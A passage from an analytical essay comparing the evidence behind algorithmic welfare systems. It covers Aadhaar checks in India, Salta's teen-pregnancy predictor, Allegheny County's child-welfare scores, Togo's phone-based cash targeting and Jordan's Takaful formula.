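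The same researchers later ran a trial of such a system in Jharkhand, where the state was introducing Aadhaar checks in its ration shops, and again randomised which subdistricts went first. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) separates the reform into two stages.

In the first stage, customers had to pass the fingerprint check. On average this did not reduce theft, but benefits fell by about 10 per cent for the roughly 23 per cent of households that had not yet linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card.

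In the second stage, officials used the machines' records to work out how much grain each dealer should have left, and cut new deliveries by that amount. Theft now fell sharply, but many dealers no longer had the grain the records implied, and they passed part of the shortage on to their customers. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point over the whole reform, and they repeat this estimate in the version published in 2025.

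The researchers and their critics disagree about how to describe these results. The economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors had already called the Jharkhand checks "pain without gain" after their own household survey. In an exchange about Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, they argue that the trial confirms this and that the researchers' summary is misleading, because the fall in theft came from a short-lived episode. The researchers defend their account. The randomised part of the study supports Drèze's view of the fingerprint check itself. But the researchers have a good case that the records it produced could help fight corruption, provided the state did not make customers bear the loss of what dealers had stolen earlier.

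Reviewing both trials afterwards, Muralidharan and colleagues put safeguards first among five suggestions for biometric welfare schemes.

The Jharkhand findings appeared 17 months after the Supreme Court's judgment. While Andhra Pradesh had used its rollout to test whether its cards helped, the national government went from enrolment to compulsory checks with strong evidence of theft but little evidence about the effects of the checks.

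### The dispute over savings

The government did have a large figure for savings. The World Bank's 2016 report on digital technology put Aadhaar's potential savings at $11 billion a year. The government attached the relevant pages to an affidavit for the Supreme Court in April 2017, according to *Claims of savings from Aadhaar are an exercise in puffery*, published by PUCL, an Indian civil liberties group.

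The $11 billion savings figure had a poor basis. The study cited in the World Bank's footnote gave $11 billion as the value of the payments made and did not estimate savings, according to The Wire's *The curious case of the World Bank and Aadhaar savings*. Economists including Dreze and Khera (2018), in *Aadhaar's $11-billion question*, challenged the figure. The bank then replaced the footnote but kept the number, according to The Quint's *Why Did Jaitley Cite Debunked Claim of Aadhaar Saving $11 Billion?*. The new footnote applied the reductions in leakage found by two studies, one on cooking gas and the other on the Andhra Pradesh smartcards, to all of India's welfare programmes, worth about $70 billion. This assumes that every programme would lose about 16 per cent less, whatever form its corruption took. The majority in the Supreme Court of India said that praise from the World Bank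 and others had not influenced it.

The cooking-gas claim was disputed. From late 2014 the government paid gas subsidies into people's bank accounts, and it said this had saved 147 billion rupees ($2.2 billion) in the year to March 2015. The International Institute for Sustainable Development, a think tank, put the saving at no more than $21 million, about a hundredth as much. A petroleum ministry official stood by the government's estimate, telling Zhong (2016), "Certainly the government saved that much money." The World Bank and the Center for Global Development had accepted the calculations behind the government's estimate.

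Reetika Khera, an economist who has studied Aadhaar in several welfare programmes, raises a more basic objection, which Chandrachud quotes at length. When a government spends less on a benefit after adding an identity check, two things may have happened:

fall in spending = payments to false claimants stopped + payments to genuine claimants stopped

Stopping a payment is a saving only if the recipient was not entitled to it. Khera says that the government also counted payments wrongly denied to eligible people. In Rajasthan, officials had wrongly recorded living pensioners as dead and presented the unpaid pensions as a gain from Aadhaar. In Jharkhand, pensioners were dropped from the pension list because they had not completed the paperwork to link their Aadhaar number, or because someone had linked it wrongly. Of 100 pensioners in a small study near Ranchi, the state capital, 16 were receiving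 no pension because of Aadhaar-related problems.

Counted this way, wrongly excluding people increases the reported savings, so a savings figure cannot show whether poor people gained. To find out, an official would have to trace a sample of the deleted names and check how many belonged to real people. The claimed savings have kept growing nonetheless. Biometric Update's *Indian government official claims $29B in savings from Aadhaar* reports that in 2022 the head of NITI Aayog, a government policy institute, put total savings at 2.22 trillion rupees (about $29 billion) and said that digital identity had improved equity.

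NewsClick asks why middle-class Indians do not have to give a fingerprint for every bank transaction. Part of the reason is that banks have other ways to identify customers, and a customer who keeps getting locked out can move to another bank. A family with one ration shop cannot switch, which is a reason to ask for stronger evidence before making its food depend on a fingerprint check.

### Face scans for mothers and young children

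In July 2025 the government made a similar check compulsory for food rations given to pregnant women, new mothers and young children. Staff at village childcare centres, known as anganwadis, hand out the rations and record them in an app called Poshan Tracker. The app links each person to Aadhaar, usually with a one-time code sent to a phone, and compares a live photo of the person's face with a stored one.

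The official purpose is both to help the poor and to prevent fraud, as it was for Aadhaar. The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, says that the Aadhaar check prevents leakage, removes invented names and ensures that only registered people receive benefits. The Ministry of Women and Child Development describes facial recognition as a way to track whether services reach their final recipients.

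The ministry moved quickly, starting a pilot in five states and the city of Chandigarh in August 2024, offering the system nationally four months later and making it compulsory seven months after that. South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026) gives these dates but reports no findings from the pilot on failed matches or missed rations. LatestLY's *Face capturing, e-KYC completed for 75.12 per cent of eligible beneficiaries* says that the optional period served to train staff and verify people against the Aadhaar database. That would prepare the centres for the change but would not show whether it was worth making, which a randomised rollout like the one in Andhra Pradesh could have done.

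The Ministry of Women and Child Development had warnings about facial recognition. In March 2025, a member of Parliament asked whether it had received objections and whether it had reviewed the procedure in view of the difficulties mothers and staff were having. Workers' unions said the software would fail women whose faces had changed through pregnancy, illness or age, according to BOOM's *AI facial recognition is denying food to pregnant women across India*. When the rule took effect, staff described technical faults, missed rations and pressure from officials in Down To Earth's *Mandatory facial recognition for women’s nutrition scheme sparks fears of exclusion*.

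BOOM's *When a face scan decides who eats and who keeps their job* describes one attempt at a face scan, in which a worker named Meena asked a woman to keep her face straight, blink once and perhaps pull her scarf over her head, because the woman had worn one in the stored photograph. BOOM also analysed the app and found that it used Google's ML Kit, a set of ready-made software tools. Until then, the public had not known whose technology the app used.

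It is much less clear how many people went without food. BOOM reports that nearly half of those eligible had not received rations through the system by the end of 2025. Some may have collected food without a scan, or not collected it for other reasons. The official numbers are also inconsistent. Ministry sources quoted in Deccan Herald's *2.79 crore Anganwadi kids avail benefits of take-home ration scheme* said 27.9 million beneficiaries, or 52.68 per cent, had received rations through the system, but 27.9 million is 59 per cent of the total they gave.

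In August 2026, two opposition members of Parliament asked the ministry how many people had received their food late or not at all because of the app, the face scan or the Aadhaar check. South First reports that the ministry did not provide the figure. It replied that 97.87 per cent of the 43.7 million people eligible for take-home rations had been verified and matched by June, which left 932,322 people unmatched. The rate was 99.94 per cent in Karnataka, 90.91 per cent in Kerala and 74.99 per cent in Arunachal Pradesh, a mountainous state in the far north-east.

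The ministry also listed its safeguards. Staff can match faces without an internet connection, a woman who cannot come in person can name someone to collect for her, and a helpline takes calls in 17 languages. These measures may have prevented many failures, and matching has clearly improved since 2025. But the members had asked who was fed, and a match shows only that the software recognised someone. One of the two members, Mansoor Ali Khan, said, "Those safeguards matter, but where is the outcome data?" He promised to ask again next session.

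## Predicting which families need help: Salta and Allegheny County

An Aadhaar check happens when someone asks for a benefit, but some governments also use data to find families before they ask, hoping to help them earlier. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using a statistical model to score reports of child abuse and neglect. In June 2017 the Argentine province of Salta joined Microsoft in a project to predict which girls would become pregnant as teenagers. Officials presented both systems as early help for vulnerable families. Allegheny's system went through years of reviews and academic studies, many of which used the county's own data. Experts who wanted to check Salta's had to rely on a single document that a Microsoft developer had put online.

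### Salta's list of girls

Poverty and teenage pregnancy were real problems in Salta. *Predictive puericulture in Argentina* (Hagerty, Aranda and Jemio, 2023) puts the share of people living in poverty there at 45.5 per cent. *Inteligencia artificial y sesgos* (Pedace, Schleider and Balmaceda, 2023) reports that mothers under 19 had 4,914 babies there in 2017, more than 18 per cent of all births.

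The data came from a survey of low-income districts in the provincial capital in 2016 and 2017. It covered just under 300,000 people, including 12,692 girls and young women aged 10 to 19. For each of these girls and women, it recorded details such as age, ethnicity, disability, neighbourhood, household size, whether the bathroom had hot water, and whether she was or had ever been pregnant. Hagerty and colleagues report that the province did not collect the same information from boys and men, and that the data apparently left out contraception, sex education and sexual violence.

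Microsoft's software used these records to build a boosted decision tree, a model that combines many small decision trees, with each new tree correcting the errors of the one before. The province's Ministry of Early Childhood received the resulting list of girls' names, each with a probability of pregnancy.

Governor Juan Manuel Urtubey said on a popular television programme on 11 April 2018 that the system could identify five or six years ahead, by name and address, which girls were "86 per cent predestined to have a teenage pregnancy". At a Microsoft event three weeks earlier, he had said the province already knew of almost 500 such girls. The ministry's technology coordinator, Pablo Abeleira, said the model had been nearly 90 per cent accurate in a pilot. The Eticas Foundation, which studies the social effects of algorithms, puts the model's false-positive rate at 15 per cent.

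Even if these figures were correct, the list could be mostly wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 girls in a group of 1,000 will become pregnant as teenagers and the model flags 90 of them. With a false-positive rate of 15 per cent, it also flags 135 of the other 900. Only 90 of the 225 girls on the ministry's list, or 40 per cent, will then become pregnant as teenagers.

### How copied records inflated the accuracy

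Journalists traced the governor's claims to a document on GitHub, a website for sharing code, by Facundo Davancens, a developer at Microsoft. In 2018 the applied AI laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires (LIAA) reviewed the method he described and found three serious problems. Its critique appears in English in the AI Incident Database's *About the automatic prediction of teenage pregnancies* (2019).

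The main one concerned how Davancens had tested the model. To find out whether a model can predict anything, a developer has to try it on people whose records it did not learn from. In Salta this went wrong as follows:

1. The data contained fewer girls in the pregnancy group than outside it, and Davancens wanted the two groups to be more equal in size.
2. He used a method called SMOTE, which enlarges the smaller group by adding artificial records. These are copies of real records with small changes.
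3. He then divided the enlarged file at random into training data, from which the model would learn, and evaluation data, which would show how well it had learned.
4. A girl's original record could therefore land in the training data while near-copies of it landed in the evaluation data.
5. The model could get those copies right by memorising the original, without having learned anything that applied to other girls.

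Such overlap is very likely. If a file holds *k* versions of a record and a share *t* of the whole file goes into training, the chance that a version in the evaluation data has at least one near-copy in the training data is

1 − (1 − t)^(k − 1)

With five versions of each record and 70 per cent of the file used for training (again invented figures), this comes to 1 − 0.3⁴, or about 99 per cent. Davancens could have avoided the problem by splitting the real records first and then copying only those in the training data.

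The laboratory illustrated the error with a model given only the girls' names. Such a model could not predict pregnancy in anyone new, but it would score very well on this kind of test because many of the names in the evaluation data would also be in the training data. Salta's model did not use names, but a combination of age, neighbourhood, ethnicity, access to hot water and household size can identify one person almost as well. The laboratory concluded that nobody could know the system's true accuracy.

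The second problem was that families often hide teenage pregnancies, and some end them in secret. The survey may therefore have recorded a larger share of them in some parts of society than in others, and a model trained on it would treat the difference in recording as a difference in risk.

The third problem would have remained even with perfect records and a proper test. The survey recorded whether a girl was or had been pregnant and what her circumstances were on the same day. At best, a model can learn from this to recognise girls who have already been pregnant. To predict a pregnancy five or six years ahead, it would need records made that long before the pregnancy.

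The critique applies to the method that Davancens published, and the ministry may have used something different. Luciana Ferrer, who co-wrote the critique, told the Argentine newspaper El Cronista that the work contained an error if the province had really used his method. She also thought someone could do the job better with more care. But the GitHub document was the only public description of the system, so the ministry was best placed to show whether the critics had the wrong version.

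### What officials replied

The recorded replies from officials and Microsoft did not address the copied records. A Microsoft representative said the algorithms identify characteristics that could lead to these problems and "warn the government to work on their prevention", according to Global Voices' *Decolonising AI* (2020). The company also said people had provided the information voluntarily. When critics objected that the data was stored on servers outside Argentina, the ministry replied that this complied with the relevant laws.

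Officials were vague about the help they would provide. When an interviewer asked the head of the project what would happen to a girl on the list, he spoke of strengthening the family and a "human approach". When asked whether this included sex education and condoms, he said only that his team passed the results to the relevant departments. Pedace and colleagues point out that the province never specified a protocol or follow-up, or said whether it had measured the effect of its actions.

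In September 2018 the World Wide Web Foundation, which campaigns for an open internet, urged the ministry to publish a technical report, document the system's impact and explain how the model was supposed to reduce teenage pregnancy. According to Hagerty and colleagues, the ministry did not do so.

Outcome evidence would have been especially important because teenage births were falling across Argentina. They dropped from 94,079 in 2017 to 46,236 in 2022, according to Primera Edición, a regional newspaper that credits a national prevention programme for the decline. A fall in Salta would therefore not have shown by itself that the algorithm had helped.

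Despite the lack of such evidence, four more Argentine provinces and La Guajira in Colombia were negotiating to adopt the system by the time of the foundation's report. A blog article from the Inter-American Development Bank praised the ministry's wider scheme for collecting data house by house to fight child malnutrition, and said such initiatives should be more the norm than the exception. It mentioned recognition from UNICEF and Microsoft but gave no figures on malnutrition. By contrast, the bank had piloted laptops in Haiti because nobody had properly evaluated them.

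Journalists started investigating the system within days of Urtubey's television appearance, and feminist groups published an open letter. Much of this attention came from the abortion debate. Urtubey opposed legal abortion, and his appearance came in the week that Congress opened hearings on it. One of the charities involved belonged to Abel Albino, a doctor who campaigned against abortion and condoms. Without the debate, the copied records might have stayed unnoticed on GitHub.

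None of these critics could make the ministry do anything. Balmaceda, Pedace and Schleider (2023) report in *What Artificial Intelligence is hiding* that the programme ended because a new administration took over after the 2019 elections, not because activists had criticised it. The programme was thus closely scrutinised but held to a very low standard of evidence. The wish to help poor girls may have contributed to this, but Urtubey relied at least as much on the appeal of new technology. He told a journalist that the system would have been science fiction twenty years earlier and that using it now was good sense.

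### How Allegheny scores a call

In 2014 Allegheny County's Department of Human Services invited proposals for predictive tools in an open competition, and it chose a team that included the Centre for Social Data Analytics at Auckland University of Technology, according to *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024). *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that the developers had records of about 80,000 hotline calls from 2008 to 2016, linked to data from child protection, mental health, and drug and alcohol services.

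The model they built, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, is used after someone calls the county's hotline to report a child at risk. A call screener then decides whether to send an investigator. The screener can look up hundreds of pieces of information about the child and the adults involved, but doing this well for every call is hard. The tool condenses the information into a score from 1 to 20 that reflects how likely the county is to place the child in foster care within two years. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) says that the county's guidelines strongly encourage an investigation for the highest scores, but staff make the decision.

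The tool is only moderately good at ranking children by risk. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) cites a county report that gives the tool's AUC as 0.72. This means that, given a random child who was later removed from home and a random child who was not, the tool gives the first child the higher score about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### The checks on the Allegheny tool

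Before the launch, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill analysed the tool's ethics for the county and supported using it, with safeguards. After the launch, the county commissioned an independent impact evaluation, which compared decisions before and after the tool was introduced. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) gives the analysis and the evaluation as examples of how child welfare agencies have responded to concerns about such tools. According to Grimon and Mills, this evaluation and a later one with a similar design found that racial disparities in the county's interventions had narrowed, but their findings on children's welfare were less clear. Before-and-after studies like these are weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

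*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* then examined whether screeners followed wrong scores that the tool had displayed because of a technical fault. Screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

Another group, led by Hao-Fei Cheng and Logan Stapleton, compared four years of decisions about Black and white children. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9 percentage points under the screeners' actual decisions, and would have been 20 points if the county had simply followed the algorithm. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises the result as workers reducing the tool's racial bias by overriding it.

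The county disputed the data. On 19 April 2022 its staff told the researchers that the county's own analysis used a different dataset, prepared differently, and eight days later they sent a new file covering all reports from January 2015 to July 2018. The researchers repeated their work and published it as *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022). The main finding held, although some smaller ones changed. The county also rightly said that staff could always override the tool, so the 20-point gap applies to an automatic system that the county never ran. The study is good evidence against automating the decision but does not show that the tool made disparities worse than they were without it.

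In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit of statisticians, published an audit based on county data. They argued that the developers' technical choices were really policy choices. For example, the tool considered whether a person had ever been in jail or used public mental health services, so families could not leave their past behind.

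The writer Virginia Eubanks had already objected in her book *Automating Inequality* that such tools oversample the poor. The county's records show when a family uses a public clinic but not when it pays for private therapy. The Associated Press investigated the tool in 2022, and in January 2023 it reported that the US Justice Department was examining concerns about discrimination against parents with disabilities.

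Most of this scrutiny was about fairness, and much less of it was about whether children were any safer. Other agencies took up predictive tools without waiting for evidence on safety. By 2021, 26 states had considered such tools for child welfare and 11 were using them, according to an ACLU survey cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*. Allegheny had begun work by 2018 on a similar score to help allocate housing to homeless people. Allegheny therefore looks fairly similar to Salta on the first of the three signs of a lowered bar, expansion before outcome evidence.

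### Hello Baby and the rules on consent

The hotline tool scores a family only after someone has reported it. In 2020 the county launched Hello Baby, which offers support to families with newborns and uses another model to decide which families to offer the most. This model estimates the chance that the county will remove the child from home within the first three years. The county scores families unless they opt out, and parents can turn down the support. The county has said it will not use these scores in abuse investigations.

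| System | Who gets a score | Consent to scoring | What a high score leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Children named in a report to the hotline | Not required | A strong push to investigate the family |
| Hello Baby | Newborns | Assumed unless the parents opt out | An offer of intensive support, which they can refuse |
| Salta | Girls aged 10 to 19 in the surveyed districts | From the head of the household, for minors | Referral to the ministry, with no published protocol |

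Because the program is meant to help, parents have more say than under the hotline tool, which is reasonable when the outcome is an offer and not an investigation. But the same purpose also made it acceptable to score families whom nobody had accused of anything, using records they had created for other reasons, such as getting treatment for addiction. Although the support is voluntary, a mother can refuse a visit only after the county has ranked her as likely to lose her child.

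There is a decent case for enrolling parents unless they opt out, instead of asking them to opt in. New parents are busy and tired, and those who most need help may be least likely to return a form. The county could test this guess by asking a random group of parents to opt in and comparing who takes part. Some parents may avoid the programme because the department that offers help also removes children. Its promise to keep the two uses apart therefore matters, but a later administration could break it.

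Calling participation "voluntary" obscured much more in Salta. The official aim was to protect girls, but Balmaceda and colleagues say that surveyors interviewed heads of household, especially fathers, about intimate matters without inviting the girls to take part. Some of those girls may have become pregnant through rape by a relative, so the person who gave consent could have been the abuser.

Hello Baby also needs evidence about outcomes, because the model may accurately predict which newborns face the greatest danger while the visits and advice do nothing to reduce it.

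### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills ran a trial in a large Colorado county, using a tool much like Allegheny's hotline tool and from the same designers. They tested whether giving staff the score makes children safer, a question most of the work on Allegheny had left open.

In this county, small teams of social workers meet each weekday morning to review new reports and decide which families to investigate. During the trial, from November 2020 to March 2022, a lottery determined whether a team could see a household's scores. A household kept its status if someone reported it again. This was an improvement on an earlier trial of a similar tool, in which families went back into the lottery with every new report, so many in the comparison group eventually got a score too. The sample was 4,681 children in 2,832 reports.

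The model was trained on about 500,000 past records and had an AUC of 0.76. It relied mainly on the family's history with child protection and did not use the new allegation. The claims made for it were more modest than those made in Salta. A child with the highest score, 20, had a 48 per cent chance of removal within two years, and a child with a score of 15 had a 14 per cent chance.

To measure harm, the researchers used hospital records from the whole state, which the designers of the tool had not had. They combined six kinds of visit that are associated with abuse or neglect, such as injuries, avoidable emergency visits and exposure to drugs, into one index. The results were:

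- Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower among children whose scores the teams could see.
- The harm index was 0.05 standard deviations lower. For comparison, children who went into foster care during the trial scored 0.46 higher on it than other children.
- The share of children in the worst 1 per cent of the index fell by 60 per cent.
- The teams investigated about as many families as before, roughly 30 per cent of reports.

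The tool therefore seems to have helped the county make better choices about which families to investigate, without sending investigators to more homes. Staff did not investigate high-scoring children more often, so the improvement did not come from following the scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that teams spent more time on the new allegation and on what had changed at home, because the score summed up the family's history in one number. Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm would have done worse without the staff, although the trial had no group in which it decided alone.

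No one could have predicted this from the model's AUC, because the same scores might have made decisions worse if staff had relied on them and paid less attention to the caller.

The evidence for the benefit is encouraging but not conclusive. The effect on the harm index was only just statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.046). The researchers had named the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how they would combine them, and they had not planned the comparison of the worst 1 per cent. Hospital visits are also an indirect measure of abuse. The study was part of a wider research programme led by the tool's designers, though the researchers registered the trial beforehand.

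The study leaves the argument about race largely unresolved. Only 3.6 per cent of the children were Black. Teams that could see the scores investigated low-scoring Black children less often, at a rate closer to that for other low-scoring children, and the researchers found no clear rise in harm. The gaps in harm between racial and income groups also appeared to halve, but these estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance. The county is richer than the American average and 92 per cent white, so the results may not apply to Pittsburgh.

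The trial also shows that a county can test a tool like this without taking away anything families already had. Children in the comparison group went through the ordinary process, in which staff could look up almost all of the same information themselves. When the trial ended, the county made the scores available for everyone. Allegheny could have introduced its own tool this way in 2016.

### Why Allegheny faced more scrutiny

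Officials in both Salta and Allegheny County said they wanted to help vulnerable families early, so that aim cannot explain why Allegheny's system received so much more detailed scrutiny. It may explain why both governments went ahead without strong evidence about outcomes, but the other causes of weak scrutiny described at the beginning could also explain this.

The power to remove children explains part of the difference. An investigation can end with a child in foster care, so parents, lawyers and civil rights groups have strong reasons to examine what triggers an investigation, and federal disability law gives them a way to complain. A girl on Salta's list faced stigma and unwanted visits, harms that are harder to take to court.

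High stakes do not guarantee that a government will accept outside scrutiny, however. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of why organisations abandon algorithms, includes a system that Chile's social development ministry used to score children's risk. An outside audit found that the system relied on direct measures of poverty rather than safety and encouraged too much intervention in poor neighbourhoods. The ministry rejected the results. Spain's interior ministry refused requests to audit a tool that assesses the danger to victims of domestic violence.

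Allegheny's housing score estimates whether a homeless person will go to jail, enter hospital for a mental health crisis or make four or more emergency visits within a year, and the county uses it to offer housing. Researchers have studied the score's effect on racial disparities even though it cannot lead to a child being removed from a family. They could do so because the county keeps linked records and works with universities.

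Local institutions therefore seem to matter most. Allegheny published its plans, paid for an evaluation and gave outsiders enough data to produce embarrassing findings. When it thought that researchers had used the wrong file, it sent them a better one. Capable critics in Buenos Aires found a basic error in Salta's programme within months, but the ministry did not have to give them the data or answer them. The province was also short of money and expertise, as the Eticas Foundation notes, and depended on Microsoft for the technology and the people who understood it. The comparison is imperfect, because the Salta programme had ended by the time most of the studies of Allegheny appeared, and researchers have more to study when a system lasts longer.

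In May 2026 Argentina's national government announced plans for a more ambitious system, a "social digital twin" that would use AI to combine state databases of personal information, simulate policies and predict their effects. In a formal request for information, García (2026), a member of the Chamber of Deputies, asked where the training data came from, whether humans would supervise the system and how anyone could audit it.

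## Choosing who receives cash aid: Togo and Jordan

Governments also score households to decide which ones get money. These systems determine who will receive a benefit, whereas Aadhaar's fingerprint check happens when someone collects one. In many poorer countries, most people work informally and no tax record shows what they earn, so officials estimate poverty from other information. Togo did this in 2020 with satellite images and phone records. Jordan has done it since 2019 with a formula that includes family size, electricity use and the age of the family car. Togo and Jordan both said they wanted to reach people in need, but outsiders could learn far more about the mistakes in Togo's system than in Jordan's.

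### How Togo estimated poverty from phone records

In April 2020, Togo's government launched Novissi, which means "solidarity" in the Ewé language, to support people who could not work because of the Covid-19 lockdown. The government had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, had not recorded wealth, so it used a voter roll, updated in late 2019, that listed the home and occupation of about 87 per cent of adults. People in and around Lomé, the capital, could register from a basic phone if the roll listed an informal occupation for them. About 510,000 of them received $20 to $22.50 a month by mobile money.

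That autumn the government and the charity GiveDirectly extended Novissi to the countryside, where they wanted to pay the poorest people in the 100 poorest cantons, Togo's smallest administrative units. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe the method they built for this:

1. They took existing estimates of the wealth of every 2.4-kilometre square in Togo, which a machine-learning model had produced from satellite images, and averaged them to rank the cantons.
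2. In September 2020 Togo's statistics institute surveyed 8,915 mobile subscribers by phone, mostly in the eligible cantons, about what they owned and how they lived.
3. The researchers matched the answers to each person's phone records and trained a model to recognise patterns of phone use that went with poverty.
4. The model then scored other subscribers, and those it ranked as poorest could register for five monthly payments.

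*Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024) reports that mobile-money operators keep the time and amount of each transaction, along with the phone numbers and balances of the sender and recipient.

### What the evaluation compared

The rural programme had enough money for 29 per cent of people in the chosen cantons, so the researchers asked what share of the poorest 29 per cent each way of choosing recipients would have missed. They did this for the real rural programme and for a hypothetical national one.

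| Way of choosing recipients | Poor people missed, rural programme | Poor people missed, national programme |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 70% | 71% |
| Informal workers (Novissi's first rule) | 78% | 76% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| The poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
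| Machine learning on phone records | 53% | 50% |

Aiken and colleagues report that the phone method cut exclusion errors by 4 to 21 per cent compared with choosing by place. These are relative figures. The share of poor people missed fell from 67 to 53 per cent in the rural programme, a 21 per cent cut, and from 52 to 50 per cent in the national one, a 4 per cent cut. An up-to-date register of every household would have missed 37 to 46 per cent of poor people nationally, depending on what it recorded. The phone method made 9 to 35 per cent more exclusion errors than that. However, Togo had no such register, and a real one would have become less accurate with age.

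The researchers had designed the method they were testing, but they published results unfavourable to it. In the national comparison, giving cash to farm workers would have missed slightly fewer poor people than their method. The rural figures also depend on a rough measure of who was poor. A phone interview was too short to record everything a household consumed, so the researchers estimated poverty from the survey answers with a formula that captured about 48 per cent of the variation in consumption. They had planned a large in-person survey for early 2021 but postponed it when infections rose again.

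They also checked whether the scores were unfair to particular groups and found that the method did not wrongly exclude women more often than men. This check covered only households with a working phone number. In rural Togo, 33 per cent of women owned a phone, compared with 71 per cent of men. People could register a SIM card on someone else's phone, but a person with no SIM could not be paid. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of such methods, also warns that phone-based aid in Afghanistan could miss the most marginalised households.

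Most people dropped out before the model's errors could affect them. Only about 40 per cent of eligible voters tried to register, and 72 per cent of those who tried succeeded, after four attempts on average. The model then picked out 47 per cent of the poor. If these three hurdles were independent of one another, the share of poor people who got the money would be

0.40 × 0.72 × 0.47 ≈ 0.14

The true share was probably higher, because the same people tend to be excluded at several steps. Even so, a better algorithm would have left most of the exclusion in place. Radio announcements and an easier form might have reduced it more.

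### What the emergency excused

The pandemic was a good reason to pay people before a register existed. It also partly excuses the first rule, which was to choose informal workers. That rule was worse than a lottery at finding the poorest, but the government was then trying to replace wages lost in the lockdown.

The emergency still left time for testing. The phone survey took two weeks, and the researchers used it both to train the model and to compare it with the alternatives. Payments began in November, about two months later. A government with more time than Togo had would find it hard to argue that such a test was impractical.

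The case for phone data also weakens once a crisis has passed. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, the share of selected people who were poor fell by 10 to 14 per cent, erasing nearly all of the advantage over selecting people by where they lived. The method therefore needs regular surveys to stay accurate, and a government that can run them may do better to ask people directly. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) estimates that in Togo, aid guided by satellite images alone would cost 18 per cent more than aid guided by survey data. It adds that finding out who is eligible costs little compared with the payments.

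The *Nature* evaluation covers who was chosen, not how the money affected them. Those effects could be studied in the rural programme because some eligible people served as a randomly selected comparison group. *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021) used this comparison to examine how the payments affected phone sharing.

### How Jordan ranks households

Jordan's programme, Takaful, began in May 2019 with help from World Bank loans. The same loans supported economic reforms that removed fuel subsidies and raised sales tax, and the cash was meant to reduce the harm to poor families. The National Aid Fund, the government's welfare agency, runs the programme, which has been called the Unified Cash Transfer since 2022. In the first half of that year, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places.

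The agency first uses records from 37 government bodies to remove households that do not qualify, such as those headed by a soldier or a civil servant. It then ranks the rest with a proxy means test, a formula that estimates income from things that are easier to observe. Statisticians take a survey in which households reported their finances, work out how strongly each characteristic goes with income, and apply the resulting weights to families outside the survey. The agency said it used 57 such indicators. Janz and Nimeh (2025), in *Harnessing Administrative Data for Impact*, give the final step:

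score = the higher of estimated income and reported income ÷ number of people in the household

In 2022 a household needed a score below 119.2 dinars (about $168) a month to qualify for aid. The agency had planned a limit of 123 dinars but lowered it, partly for lack of money.

Taking the higher of the two incomes protects the budget against people who hide their earnings, but it also prevents a family from correcting an overestimate by reporting what it really earns. Another 11 rules remove households that look too well off, and none adds a poor household that the formula missed.

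### Human Rights Watch's findings and the replies

Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) draws on 70 interviews from October 2021 to April 2023. Forty-five were with people who had applied for Takaful or similar support, and most of the others were with charity staff, officials and shop workers who help people apply. The researchers also read 395 posts and comments in two Facebook groups, along with World Bank documents.

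Many of the problems they found came from indicators that can reflect either wealth or poverty. The formula treats high electricity use as a sign of wealth, but poor families in Amman often live in badly insulated flats with old appliances, which use more electricity. Owning a car counts against a family even when the car is old, and in the village of Burbaita people needed cars to fetch water. One activist there had six or seven neighbours' cars registered in his name so that the neighbours could apply for aid.

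Ten applicants said they had overstated their income or understated their expenses because the website rejected applications in which expenses exceeded income. Abdelhameed, a coffee-shop worker, earned 250 dinars a month and spent about twice that, with help from relatives abroad. False figures make the ranking less accurate, and overstating income can cause a family to lose its place.

Stereotypes about poverty affected how staff checked applications. During a video visit, an interviewer asked one couple to point the camera at "something that shows that you are really in need, something messy". A man said an interviewer had examined his furniture and that good furniture would mean rejection.

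The agency itself confirmed the clearest case of unequal treatment, which is that it counts only Jordanian citizens when it calculates household size. Jordanian women usually cannot pass their citizenship on to their children, so the agency counts a Jordanian woman with a Syrian husband and three children as living alone. That makes her look less poor, and if she is chosen, she gets the minimum payment.

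Interviews are good for finding out how a rule goes wrong, but they cannot measure how often it does. Many applicants could also only guess why they had not qualified, because the only explanation in the standard message was that they were "not among the poorest". The agency received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022, when 107 of its employees were working on the programme.

In its reply, the agency said only a car less than five years old or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars automatically excluded applicants, and about a quarter of recipients owned cars. It said stated expenses could exceed income by about 20 per cent. It declined to give Human Rights Watch the full list of indicators and weights, which it described as internal and "constantly changing". The World Bank called Takaful one of the "most redistributive and cost-effective" programmes against poverty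 in Jordan, and said it expected to disclose an evaluation of the algorithm in July 2023.

### Why both sides can be right

A system can direct money to poor households much better than the alternatives and still leave most of those households without aid. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 households are poor and the government can afford to pay 150 households.

| Way of choosing | Poor households paid | Other households paid | Poor households left out |
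|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 45 | 105 | 255 |
| Ranking by formula | 120 | 30 | 180 |
| Perfect knowledge | 150 | 0 | 150 |

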